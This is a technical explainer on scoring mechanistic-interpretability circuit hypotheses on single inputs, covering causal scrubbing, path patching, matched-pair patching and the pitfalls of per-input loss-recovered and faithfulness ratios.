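# Scoring a circuit hypothesis on a single input

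## Circuit hypotheses and the tests that average over many inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field often describe circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim produce a given behaviour. A circuit hypothesis specifies precisely which components and paths matter for the behaviour and, optionally, what information each carries. To test one, researchers overwrite the parts of the network that should not matter and check whether the behaviour remains. They usually do this on a large set of inputs and report an average.

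Some uses of a circuit hypothesis require knowing whether it holds on a single input, not only on average. Suppose a team has worked out how a language model handles a certain kind of question, and tests support their explanation on average. The model then answers a new question, and reviewers rate the answer highly. The rating doesn't show whether the answer came from the mechanism the team found or from some other part of the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) list a version of this problem under future work in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They suggest that if a hypothesis explains a behaviour throughout training but stops explaining it in deployment, one could flag the output as having a different "reason" behind it, even when the output looks the same as before.

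Most of the methods for checking a circuit hypothesis on a single input come from two tests, causal scrubbing and path patching. Both were designed for datasets, so it matters exactly where they average over inputs.

### Graphs, activations and swaps

Researchers represent a trained network as a computational graph, in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries a value from one computation to the next. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A node's activation is the value it outputs on a given input. Researchers can draw the graph more or less finely, with one node standing for a whole layer or a single head, as long as the redrawn graph gives the same output as the original on every input under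 study.

A circuit is then a subgraph. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, tends to continue a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads.

The nodes of a subgraph take inputs from nodes outside it, so a tester has to replace those outside values. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with each node's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with each node's activation on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a component's neutral state. *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that introduced the first of the two tests, rejects the mean as well. It argues that people who call a component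 unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Replacing its activation with one from a random other input keeps the component's usual statistical properties and removes only their connection to the current input.

The choice of ablation method affects the score a good deal. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the 26-head circuit on a scale from 0 (an empty circuit) to 1 (the full model). The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation.

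In a resampling test, the reference input $x$ is the one on which the tester examines the model's behaviour. A source input is another input that supplies a replacement activation. The tester draws source inputs from a set called the resampling pool, which in both tests below is normally the dataset or the part of it that the hypothesis allows.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing makes every activation swap that should be harmless under the hypothesis, all in the same run, and then measures what is left of the behaviour. This requires a hypothesis in a strict format with three parts:

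- The model graph $G$ is the network drawn as above, extended by the loss (a number for how badly the output misses the correct label). The label counts as part of the input.
- The interpretation graph $I$ is a much smaller graph that a person can read. Its nodes compute features such as "is the first number greater than 3?".
- The correspondence $c$ assigns to each node of $I$ its own node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ must have one between the matching nodes.

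Nodes of $G$ that have no partner in $I$ count as unimportant. The correspondence pairs nodes but does not map feature values to activation values. The test can therefore check only a weaker claim, that when two inputs give an interpretation node the same value, their activations at the matching model node should be interchangeable.

Redwood Research illustrates the swaps with a toy model that takes three numbers and a label. Under the hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, node B whether the second does, and node D whether at least one of them does. The third number and node C play no part. Two example inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label True.

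The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. The first replaces an activation with the same node's activation on another input that has the same value for the corresponding feature. A's activation on (8, 0, 4) may replace its activation on (5, 6, 7) because both first numbers exceed 3. B's may not, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. D's may, because each input has at least one number above 3 among its first two. The second kind replaces anything that is irrelevant to a node under the hypothesis, and the replacement may come from any input. In the toy model, this covers the second and third numbers fed to A, the first and third fed to B, and everything fed to C.

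The algorithm combines these swaps by working backwards from the output node to its parents, the nodes that feed it, starting with a reference input. For each important parent, it draws a new input at random from those in the dataset that agree with the reference input on that parent's feature. It then repeats the procedure at that parent, with the new input as the reference. It takes the activations of all the unimportant parents from one input drawn at random without conditions. Once the procedure reaches the input nodes, the values run forward, and each node computes its ordinary function on the mixture it receives.

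Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). D needs an input in which at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, and the draw gives (1, 9, 2). To agree with (1, 9, 2), A needs an input whose first number does not exceed 3, and the draw gives (2, 8, 5). B needs one whose second number does exceed 3, and the draw gives (0, 4, 6). C takes its activation from an arbitrary input, (7, 1, 1). One level further down, A keeps the 2 but receives its other two numbers from another input, and B likewise keeps only the 4. The loss compares the altered network's output with the reference input's label, True, although none of the reference input's numbers entered the calculation. If the hypothesis is right, these substitutions should not hurt the network's performance.

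A resample is one such run, with one random draw of all the source inputs it needs. Real hypotheses need many source inputs per run. The most detailed one that Redwood Research tested on a small parenthesis checker needed up to 51.

Two details matter to anyone who implements the method. First, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a PDF version of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, prints pseudocode in which the function that draws an agreeing input checks the feature of the current node. The method requires the feature of the parent, which their prose and the pseudocode in the post both use. Second, the unimportant parents of a node share one source input. Chan and colleagues treat this rule as a convention. Drawing a separate input for each of these parents would also be a reasonable experiment, but it would test a more specific hypothesis,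 since it allows strictly more swaps. With a separate draw for every unimportant node, the result would depend on how finely someone had happened to draw the graph.

Everything up to this point concerns one reference input. The average over inputs enters in the outermost loop. The algorithm draws a reference input at random from the dataset $D$, performs one run, stores the loss, and starts again with a newly drawn reference input. After $N$ runs it returns the mean. If $s$ stands for all the source inputs of a run and $L(x, s)$ for the resulting loss, the target is a double expectation, and the algorithm estimates it with a single sum:

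$$L_{\text{scrubbed}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \mid x}\,[L(x, s)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, s_i)$$

Each reference input $x_i$ in the sum is paired with only one draw $s_i$ of source inputs. A high loss in one run may therefore come from a reference input that the hypothesis handles badly or from an unlucky draw, and the mean does not separate the two.

The theory behind the method also relies on random reference inputs. Chan and colleagues prove that, over many runs, the values reaching each node of the interpretation graph have the same joint distribution as they would if the whole graph ran on ordinary inputs from $D$. They also show that the source inputs have the maximum-entropy distribution under that constraint, so scrubbing randomises as much as the constraint allows. The proof is by induction from the output node, and its first step holds because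 the reference input is drawn at random from $D$.

### Path patching

A path patching hypothesis specifies only which paths from input to output matter, not what information each component carries. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the method as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that takes less compute, because each run uses only a reference input and one source input.

Before a tester can feed different inputs to different paths, the paths have to come apart. The running example in the paper is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

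$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

The output of $f_0$ travels along two routes here, one into $f_1$ and one straight to the final sum. Replacing the activation of $f_0$ would disturb both. A transformation called Treeify therefore copies each shared part of the graph once for every place that uses it, and continues until every path has its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

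With the same $x$ in all four places this is the original network. Now suppose that, under the hypothesis, the path through both layers is unimportant and the other three matter. The tester keeps the reference input $x$ on the three claimed paths and puts a source input $x'$ on the remaining one:

$$f_1(f_0(x') + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely move.

When several paths are unimportant, they all receive the same $x'$ by default. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which three components compute the same thing and a later node averages their outputs. With a shared source input, the later node receives a value that occurs on a real input, whereas three different source inputs would give it a blend that may be unlike any value that normally occurs in the network. Using a single source input also saves computation, because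 the software can compute shared intermediate results once and reuse them. This matters because the number of paths through a residual network doubles with every layer, reaching nearly 17 million at 24 layers.

The score starts from a measure of dissimilarity $\delta$ between the intact and the patched output, for example the absolute difference in loss. Its expectation over pairs of reference and source inputs is the average unexplained effect (AUE). The same expectation for the hypothesis that no path matters is the average total effect (ATE), and the two together give a percentage:

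$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to refine an account of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after "A B ... A". On 100,000 text excerpts, the standard minimal account explained 28.2% of the effect of two such heads in a two-layer transformer. Three rounds of adding paths raised this to 48.6%, 55.2% and 73.5%. Redwood Research had earlier tested a similar pair of accounts with causal scrubbing, and reported 35% for the naive version and 86% for the refined one. The two sets of figures should not be compared directly, because the scrubbing figures compare average losses on tokens where induction is likely to help, while the path patching figures average the absolute differences over all tokens.

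### Loss recovered over a dataset

A scrubbed loss means little without a scale. Chan and colleagues construct one from two fixed points. The upper one is the loss of the intact model. The lower one is the loss after shuffling, which breaks the connection between the model's outputs and the correct labels, so that each output meets the label of some other input. Loss recovered places the scrubbed model between them:

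$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

If the loss is 0.5 for the intact model, 4.5 with its outputs shuffled and 1.5 for the scrubbed model, the hypothesis recovers 3.0 of a possible 4.0, or 75%. The shuffled loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess made with no information, because a confident model with shuffled outputs is often confidently wrong. Chan and colleagues still use it as the baseline because they want to explain why the model makes its guesses. Someone who knows nothing about the model could propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated, and under scrubbing this hypothesis gives exactly the shuffled loss and scores 0%.

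The percentage can fall below zero or exceed 100, and Chan and colleagues regard it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses, with little meaning as a fraction. In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, one author said their biggest regret about the project was believing that the numbers from causal scrubbing were easy to interpret.

The formula averages each of its three losses over the dataset before dividing, because the behaviour to be explained is itself defined over a dataset. Redwood Research starts with a dataset and a function that captures the behaviour, and sets out to explain the function's expected value on that dataset rather than the full distribution of its outputs, which would bring in noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and treat the choice of dataset as an essential part of the behaviour.

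Later work has largely kept to this. The pruning method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns a single on-off mask over a network's nodes, by minimising task loss together with a penalty on the number of nodes it keeps, and applies the same mask to every prompt. The scale on which Zhang and colleagues scored the 26 heads has the same form as loss recovered. It replaces the loss with the margin $m$ by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of its strongest rival, and the shuffled outputs with an empty circuit:

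$$F = \frac{\bar{m}_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{m}_{\text{empty}}}{\bar{m}_{\text{model}} - \bar{m}_{\text{empty}}}$$

Each bar denotes a mean over prompts.

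## What is held fixed when a single input is tested

The scrubbed loss averages over reference inputs and, for each reference input, over source inputs. To test a single input $x$, a tester can drop the average over reference inputs by using $x$ as the reference in every run and redrawing only the source inputs. Path patching allows the same change. In both cases, the hypothesis stays the same as it was for the dataset.

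The single-input versions of path patching and causal scrubbing differ more than their dataset versions do, because they use $x$ in different places. In path patching, the network processes $x$ along every path that matters under the hypothesis, whereas in causal scrubbing it often never processes $x$. A third test replaces the pool with a single partner prompt, written by hand to differ from $x$ in one respect.

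### Causal scrubbing with a fixed reference input

In fixed-reference scrubbing, the tester runs the algorithm $K$ times on the same $x$, with independently drawn sets of source inputs $s_1, \dots, s_K$, and averages the losses:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid x}\,[L(x, s)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(x, s_k)$$

For example, Redwood Research tried out causal scrubbing on a parenthesis checker, a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it passes both the count check, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the horizon check, which requires a later closing parenthesis for every opening one.

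The simplest substantial hypothesis about this network, experiment 1a, is that only three of the components that feed the output directly are important. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first digit is the layer, counting from zero) carry the result of the count check, head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon check, and the network answers "balanced" when both results are positive.

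One run of this experiment requires five inputs:

- $x_{\text{ref}}$, the reference input, supplies the label and nothing else.
- $x_{1.0}$ and $x_{2.0}$ supply the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0. The algorithm draws them separately from the strings that agree with $x_{\text{ref}}$ on the count check.
- $x_{2.1}$ supplies the output of head 2.1 and agrees with $x_{\text{ref}}$ on the horizon check.
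- $x_{\text{rand}}$ supplies everything else and may be any string in the pool.

Suppose the reference input is `(())`, which passes both checks. The algorithm might draw `())(` for head 1.0 and `)()(` for head 2.0, since both contain two parentheses of each type. For head 2.1 it might draw `()))`, where the only opening parenthesis has a closing one after it. The unrestricted draw might be `((()`. None of these four strings is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced", because each head receives a string that passes its check. The loss then compares this answer with the label of `(())`, even though the altered network never ran on that string.

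The researchers repeated the procedure 2,000 times, with a pool of 100,000 strings and a new reference input in each run. Keeping the reference input fixed would take a trivial change to the code, but it would also change what the average measures.

### Why all inputs in a class share one score

The algorithm uses $x$ in only two ways. It matches some of the source inputs to $x$ on particular features, and it takes the label from $x$. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the features on which it compares source inputs with $x$ directly, and collect their values in a list:

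$$\varphi(x) = (f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x))$$

This list settles which pool members qualify as matched source inputs. The unrestricted ones do not depend on $x$, and those at deeper levels have to match earlier source inputs instead. The distribution of $s$ therefore depends on $x$ only through $\varphi(x)$. Computing the loss requires just one more fact about $x$, its label $y(x)$. So for any two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, with source inputs $s$ and $\tilde{s}$:

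$$\varphi(x) = \varphi(\tilde{x}) \;\text{ and }\; y(x) = y(\tilde{x}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(x, s) \text{ and } L(\tilde{x}, \tilde{s}) \text{ have the same distribution}$$

This follows from the algorithm alone, so it holds for any network. Inputs that share these feature values and the label form a class. Fixed-reference scrubbing gives every input in a class the same expected score and the same spread around it.

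In experiment 1a, $\varphi(x)$ consists of the results of the two checks, which also determine the label. The pool therefore falls into four classes: strings that pass both checks, strings like `())(` that fail only the horizon check, strings like `()))` that fail only the count check, and strings like `((()` that fail both. All balanced strings pass both checks and so belong to one class. The loss of 1.31 that experiment 1a gave for balanced strings is therefore an estimate for each of them individually, whatever its length or nesting depth. Fixed-reference scrubbing can yield only four distinct numbers for the 100,000 strings, one per class. If a tester scores two balanced strings and gets different averages, the difference comes entirely from the random draws.

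Some hypotheses produce even coarser classes. If the hypothesis in experiment 1a had a separate node for the verdict "balanced", the algorithm would first draw a string with the same verdict as $x$ and then match the heads' source inputs to that string. All unbalanced strings would then share one distribution as well. Similarly, in the toy model with three numbers, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) share a distribution even though they differ on whether the second number exceeds 3, because the algorithm compares source inputs with $x$ only on whether at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3.

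This is a problem because the parenthesis checker does not treat all members of a class alike. The hypothesis predicts that head 2.0 will favour "balanced" on any string that passes the count check. Plots of the direct effect of heads 2.0 and 2.1 on the output for many strings show otherwise. Among strings that start with an opening parenthesis and fail only the horizon check, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" about half the time. It also favoured "unbalanced" on many strings with equal counts that start with a closing parenthesis. Fixed-reference scrubbing gives all these strings the same score, even though head 2.0 behaves as predicted on only some of them.

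Refining the hypothesis can split a class. In experiment 1b, the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0 became "equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start". This put `())(` and `)()(` into different classes, so `)()(` could no longer stand in for a balanced string at head 2.0. But the balanced strings stayed in one class, because they all start with an opening parenthesis. Adding any other check that all balanced strings must pass would also keep them in one class.

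Classes are usually much smaller in language models. The label is the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), and the features may include the identity of particular tokens in the prompt, so two prompts share a class only if they agree on all of these. Smaller classes make the score more informative about $x$ itself, but they also weaken the test because they permit fewer swaps. In the extreme case, the features identify $x$ uniquely. The tester can then replace an important activation only with its own value on $x$, so the only parts left to swap are those that are unimportant under the hypothesis.

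### Path patching with a fixed reference input

Path patching corresponds to this extreme. A path patching hypothesis doesn't specify which inputs are equivalent, so the claimed paths have to carry $x$ itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a version for single inputs, which they call path patching attribution. They fix $x$, sample many source inputs $x'$, and compare the patched network with the intact one on the label of $x$. If $G_H(x, x')$ is the output with $x$ on the claimed paths and $x'$ on all others, and $\ell$ is the loss, the result is

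$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,\ell(G_H(x, x'), y(x)) - \ell(G(x), y(x))\,\big]$$

This formula keeps the sign, unlike the average unexplained effect. Its value is positive when the patched network does worse on $x$ than the intact one, and negative when it does better.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this test to find out what their account of induction heads was missing. They patched every path through one induction head that their hypothesis did not include, then marked each token in a news text where the loss rose or fell. The text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction, but the next word is "Jazz". The patched model is worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" was lower. Its loss tended to be higher on names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport". The researchers concluded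 that the head also makes any earlier token more likely to recur, whatever came before it. They added the paths needed for this to their hypothesis in the third and last round of additions.

For the parenthesis checker, a tester would put `(())` on the direct paths from heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 and a random string on everything else. Another balanced string, such as `()()()`, could get a different score because the three heads would process that string instead, so path patching can distinguish members of a class. Path patching does not test whether head 2.0 carries the result of the count check, because the head's real output on $x$ reaches the final sum whatever information it contains. A perfect score shows only that the three paths are sufficient for this input.

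Neither test establishes whether head 2.0 was counting parentheses on this string. A reasonable way to get closer is to run the network on $x$ but replace head 2.0's direct contribution with its contribution on random strings that agree with $x$ on the count check. Causal scrubbing permits each of these swaps but normally makes them together with all the others. Making one swap at a time leaves the rest of the network processing $x$, so the result depends on the individual string. However, this test may miss a wrong claim about head 2.0 if the network is redundant, because swapping that head may change little when head 2.1 alone is enough to produce the right answer on $x$.

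### One hand-matched pair of prompts

In matched-pair patching, the tester writes a partner prompt $x'$ that resembles $x$ except in the feature under study. The circuit runs on $x$, and the rest of the network takes its activations from $x'$. This is path patching with a pool of one, so it involves no random draws and gives the same score every time.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a source input similar to the reference input keeps the network's activations closer to values that normally occur. It also focuses the test on one contrast, such as why the model closes a string with a double quote rather than a single one.

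The method can miss important nodes because of what the two prompts share. If a node has the same activation on $x$ and on $x'$, swapping one activation for the other changes nothing, so the node looks unimportant even if the model could not do the task without it.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a search for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks in small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. In one task, the code initialises a variable as either a set or a string. When the variable's name appears again later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in how the variable is initialised.

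The researchers believe the model works in two steps in a version of the task where every prompt uses the variable name `current`. An early attention head copies the name to the position of `set()` or the empty string. When `current` appears again, a later head uses the name to find that position and retrieve the type from it. The first step depends on the name, which is the same in both prompts of a pair.

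In the main version of the task, each pair has its own variable name, but the two prompts within a pair share it. Patching between them therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. A hypothesis that left out this part could still get a perfect score on every pair in the dataset, and averaging over more pairs would not reveal the omission. In early experiments, the researchers found it much easier to get good scores with pair patching than with mean ablation, but they were not satisfied with the resulting circuits. They give no figures for this comparison, so the evidence is the argument above and their impression of the circuits.

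The three tests differ as follows:

| Test | Claimed parts process | Other parts process | What changes between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-reference scrubbing | Source inputs that match on the claimed features | Unrestricted source inputs | All source inputs |
| Fixed-reference path patching | $x$ | One source input from the pool | That source input |
| Matched-pair patching | $x$ | The partner prompt | Nothing |

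### Choosing a pool for a new input

When $x$ comes from the dataset on which researchers developed the hypothesis, that dataset is the obvious pool. For a new input, such as a prompt from deployment, neither method has a rule for choosing the pool. The original dataset is a reasonable default because it keeps the new score comparable with the old ones. But the inputs in a pool share some properties and differ in others, and the test can detect only the parts of the network that respond to the properties that differ.

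Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrate this with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", where the number ranges from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small completes such a prompt with another number 88.1% of the time. The researchers suspected that two attention heads, 5.6 and 6.1, help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. When they corrupted the input to head 5.6 with random noise, the share of numerical completions fell to 82.5%, but when they gave the head a different number instead, the share was 88.0%. For head 6.1, the share was 83.9% with noise and 88.3% with a different number. A test that draws only on a pool of numbers therefore doesn't reveal the role of either head. The researchers consider this an advantage because they wanted to find heads that respond to the size of the number, but it would be a gap for a tester who wants to know everything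 the model needs for its answer.

The same problem can affect a whole task. In the version of the Python task where the variable is always called `current`, even a pool of all the task's prompts would never vary the name. The researchers avoided this by averaging activations over the general training data rather than the task's prompts. They also tried replacing activations with values drawn from the training data, as causal scrubbing requires, and found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. If a score drops when the tester moves from a narrow pool to a broad one, the extra swaps may have removed information that the circuit needs or produced combinations of activations that don't normally occur in the network. Reporting the score for both pools would at least show how much it depends on the choice of pool.

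A hypothesis that was correct for the original data can also be false for a new input. Suppose two paths lead to the output, one carrying $x$ and the other $f_0(x)$, and $f_0(x) \approx -x$ for every input in the dataset. The two contributions cancel, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept a hypothesis under which both paths together are unimportant. If $f_0(x)$ is far from $-x$ for a new input, the two paths in the intact network add a substantial amount, $f_0(x) + x$, to the output. Patching with a source input from the old pool brings this contribution close to zero. Fixed-reference path patching detects the difference, which is the correct result because the original claim covered only the original data.

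Fixed-reference scrubbing may miss such a change. The training data of the parenthesis checker included some tricky strings that had fooled other models. The researchers left these out of their experiments and noted that the network might need a subtly different explanation for them. If a tester takes a tricky balanced string as $x$ and the usual random strings as the pool, $x$ falls into the class of balanced strings and gets the same scrubbed loss as every other balanced string. The scrubbed runs never process $x$ itself, so they can't show whether the network handles it in a completely different way. The tester also has to run the intact network on $x$ and compare the results.

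### When no source input matches

Causal scrubbing can make a swap only if the pool contains a suitable input. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about text that contains a specific first name at three exact positions and a specific last name at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits this description.

If $x$ belongs to the pool, the search for matching inputs always succeeds, because $x$ matches itself. When nothing else matches, the algorithm replaces the activation on $x$ with itself, and the run finishes normally without testing the important parts of the hypothesis. If $x$ is new and no pool member agrees with it on the feature, the list of candidates is empty and the run cannot continue. An empty list can occur only where the algorithm compares source inputs with $x$ directly. At deeper levels, source inputs have to match an earlier source input, which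 comes from the pool and so matches itself.

The silent failure is more dangerous because it looks like success. A sensible precaution is to exclude $x$ from its own pool and count the remaining candidates for each feature before running anything. In experiment 1a, about 26% of the random strings are balanced, so a pool of 100,000 gives a balanced string at least about 26,000 candidates for every matched draw, which is ample. A language model hypothesis that refers to specific tokens may leave only a handful of candidates, or none.

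The tester then has several options, most of which change what is being tested. Redwood Research suggests producing matching inputs rather than searching a dataset for them. For text, this could mean writing new prompts with the right names at the right positions. The hypothesis stays the same, but the pool now consists of artificial prompts, which may differ from natural text in ways that affect the model.

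Another option is to accept near matches. This is attractive for a continuous feature, such as the proportion of opening parentheses in a string, because exact matches may be rare. Standard causal scrubbing allows only exact matches. Redwood Research considers this inconsistent, because the method accepts hypotheses that preserve the model's performance only approximately. Redwood has experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, so that closer matches can be more likely. Several conceptual problems remain open, including how to combine two such hypotheses.

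The tester can also make the feature coarser, for example by replacing "this particular first name" with "any first name". This enlarges the class, but the result then applies to a different hypothesis. Another option is fixed-reference path patching, which requires no agreement between inputs and works with any non-empty pool. It can show whether the claimed paths are sufficient for $x$, but not what information they carry.

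A researcher with an unusual prompt might prefer to derive a circuit from that prompt alone. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do this for large language models. They represent the model's activations as learned features and trace how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output on that prompt. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the connections between these features are quite noisy when taken over all prompts, so clean circuits require a separate graph for each prompt.

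Researchers use such a graph and the three tests above to answer different questions. A general hypothesis is stated before anyone looks at $x$, so $x$ can count against it. Researchers build an attribution graph from $x$, so a good fit to $x$ is partly a result of how they built it. They can still check the graph by intervening on the model, or apply it to other prompts as a general hypothesis that can fail.

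## Loss recovered on a single input

Fixed-reference scrubbing produces a mean scrubbed loss $\mu(x)$ for one input. To place it on the scale of loss recovered, a tester needs a counterpart at $x$ for each of the three losses in the dataset formula:

- $L_{\text{model}}(x) = \ell(G(x), y(x))$ is the intact model's loss on $x$.
- $\mu(x)$ is the scrubbed loss on $x$, averaged over resamples.
- $L_{\text{shuffled}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\ell(G(x'), y(x))]$ is the baseline. To estimate it, the tester runs the intact model on other inputs $x'$ and scores those outputs against the label of $x$.

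The per-input score is then

$$R(x) = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}(x) - \mu(x)}{L_{\text{shuffled}}(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)} \times 100\%$$

This score adapts the dataset formula and is not an established measure. As in that formula, 100% corresponds to the intact model's loss on $x$ and 0% to the baseline's.

### Where the percentage breaks down

The baseline now depends on the label of $x$, so equal scrubbed losses can get very different scores. Suppose a simplified parenthesis checker is right on every string in the pool, and its loss is 0 when it is right and 6 when it is wrong. About 26% of the strings are balanced. If $x$ is balanced, 74% of the shuffled outputs are wrong for it, and the baseline is 4.44. If $x$ is unbalanced, only 26% are wrong, and the baseline is 1.56. A scrubbed loss of 1.5 therefore scores 66% on a balanced string and 4% on an unbalanced one, although the intact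 model has a loss of 0 on both.

The score becomes unstable when the model's loss on $x$ is only slightly below the baseline loss. If the checker has a loss of 1.5 on an unbalanced string, for example, the denominator is only 0.06. A scrubbed loss of 1.4 then gives a score of 267%, and a scrubbed loss of 1.6 gives −67%. If the two losses in the denominator are equal, the score is undefined.

When the model does worse on $x$ than the baseline, the denominator is negative, so a higher scrubbed loss gives a higher score. If the checker confidently calls an unbalanced string balanced, with a loss of 6, the denominator is $1.56 - 6 = -4.44$. A scrubbed network that makes the same mistake with the same confidence still correctly scores 100%. But one that answers correctly, with a loss of 0, scores −35%, and one that is even more wrong, with a loss of 8, scores 145%. Over a whole dataset the denominator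 is positive for any model that does better than its own shuffled outputs, but on a single input it can be negative even for a good model, because good models still make mistakes.

A score outside 0% to 100% thus has no fixed meaning. With a positive denominator, a score above 100% means that the scrubbed network has a lower loss on $x$ than the intact model, perhaps because the swaps removed something that was working against the correct answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which tempt a reader into a wrong first interpretation. For one type of sentence, the circuit favored the continuation without the garden path so strongly that its faithfulness was 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. The paper concluded that the circuit probably lacked many of the features that push the model toward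 the garden-path continuation. A small denominator can also produce a high score without any missing features, so a tester should check the losses themselves before interpreting one.

Even a score inside the range can mislead. Chan and colleagues warned that loss recovered is not very meaningful as a fraction. In one of Redwood Research's own results, a refined hypothesis about the parenthesis checker recovered 72% of the loss, with a scrubbed loss of 1.22. Always guessing a 26% chance that the string is balanced would give a loss of only 0.573. The hypothesis still explained something about the network, since the baseline is the loss of a confident model with shuffled outputs. But recovering 72% of the loss doesn't mean that the scrubbed network kept 72% of the ability to tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones.

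### The order of averaging

Averaging the per-input percentages gives a different result from the dataset formula, which averages the losses first and then divides.

The difference is easiest to see with logit differences. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible answer before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's to obtain the percentage recovered. Take two inputs on which the model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.6. The circuit recovers 90% on one input and 300% on the other:

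$$\text{mean of the ratios} = \frac{90\% + 300\%}{2} = 195\%, \qquad \text{ratio of the means} = \frac{(3.6 + 0.6)/2}{(4.0 + 0.2)/2} = 100\%$$

The circuit is 0.4 too low on one input and 0.4 too high on the other, so the errors cancel and the ratio of the means looks perfect. The mean of the ratios is almost twice as high because an error of 0.4 is large compared with 0.2, the denominator of one of the ratios.

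The two calculations differ only in their weights. Write $d_i$ for the denominator on input $i$ and $r_i$ for the ratio. Then

$$\text{ratio of the means} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, r_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

In the example, the 90% has a weight of 4.0 and the 300% has a weight of 0.2. The mean of the ratios weights them equally, which lets inputs with small denominators dominate. The same identity applies to $R(x)$, where the weight is the baseline loss minus the intact loss.

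Miller and colleagues compared both orders on the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, whose discoverers had averaged before taking the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher results. Both conventions remain in use, which makes published scores hard to compare. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, defines faithfulness as the mean of the ratios. The researchers added connections to a circuit, 20 at a time, until the mean lay between 99% and 101%. With a rule like this, a single prompt can decide when the search ends. If 99 prompts score 100% and one scores 300%, the mean is 102%, and the circuit fails.

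The meaning of the score also depends on the sign of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues interpret a negative percentage as meaning that the circuit prefers the wrong answer, which is true when the model prefers the correct one. But if the model's logit difference is −1.0 and the circuit's is 0.5, the score is −50% even though the circuit prefers the correct answer and the model doesn't.

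Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define a circuit's unfaithfulness on one pair of prompts as the distance of such a ratio from 1. If $Q_{\text{model}}$ is the change in the model's output measure between the two prompts and $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ is the circuit's, then

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{model}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}$$

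The second form shows that the same absolute error affects the score more when changing the prompt changes the model's own output only slightly. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor scores on individual inputs often come from this definition rather than from defects in the circuit.

For a single input, the tester can average over resamples before or after dividing and get the same $R(x)$, because the denominator is the same in every run. The order matters if the denominator varies between runs, for instance when the tester compares each patched run with the intact model's output on that run's source input. The tester should then average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

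### The effect of one pair, and where the absolute value goes

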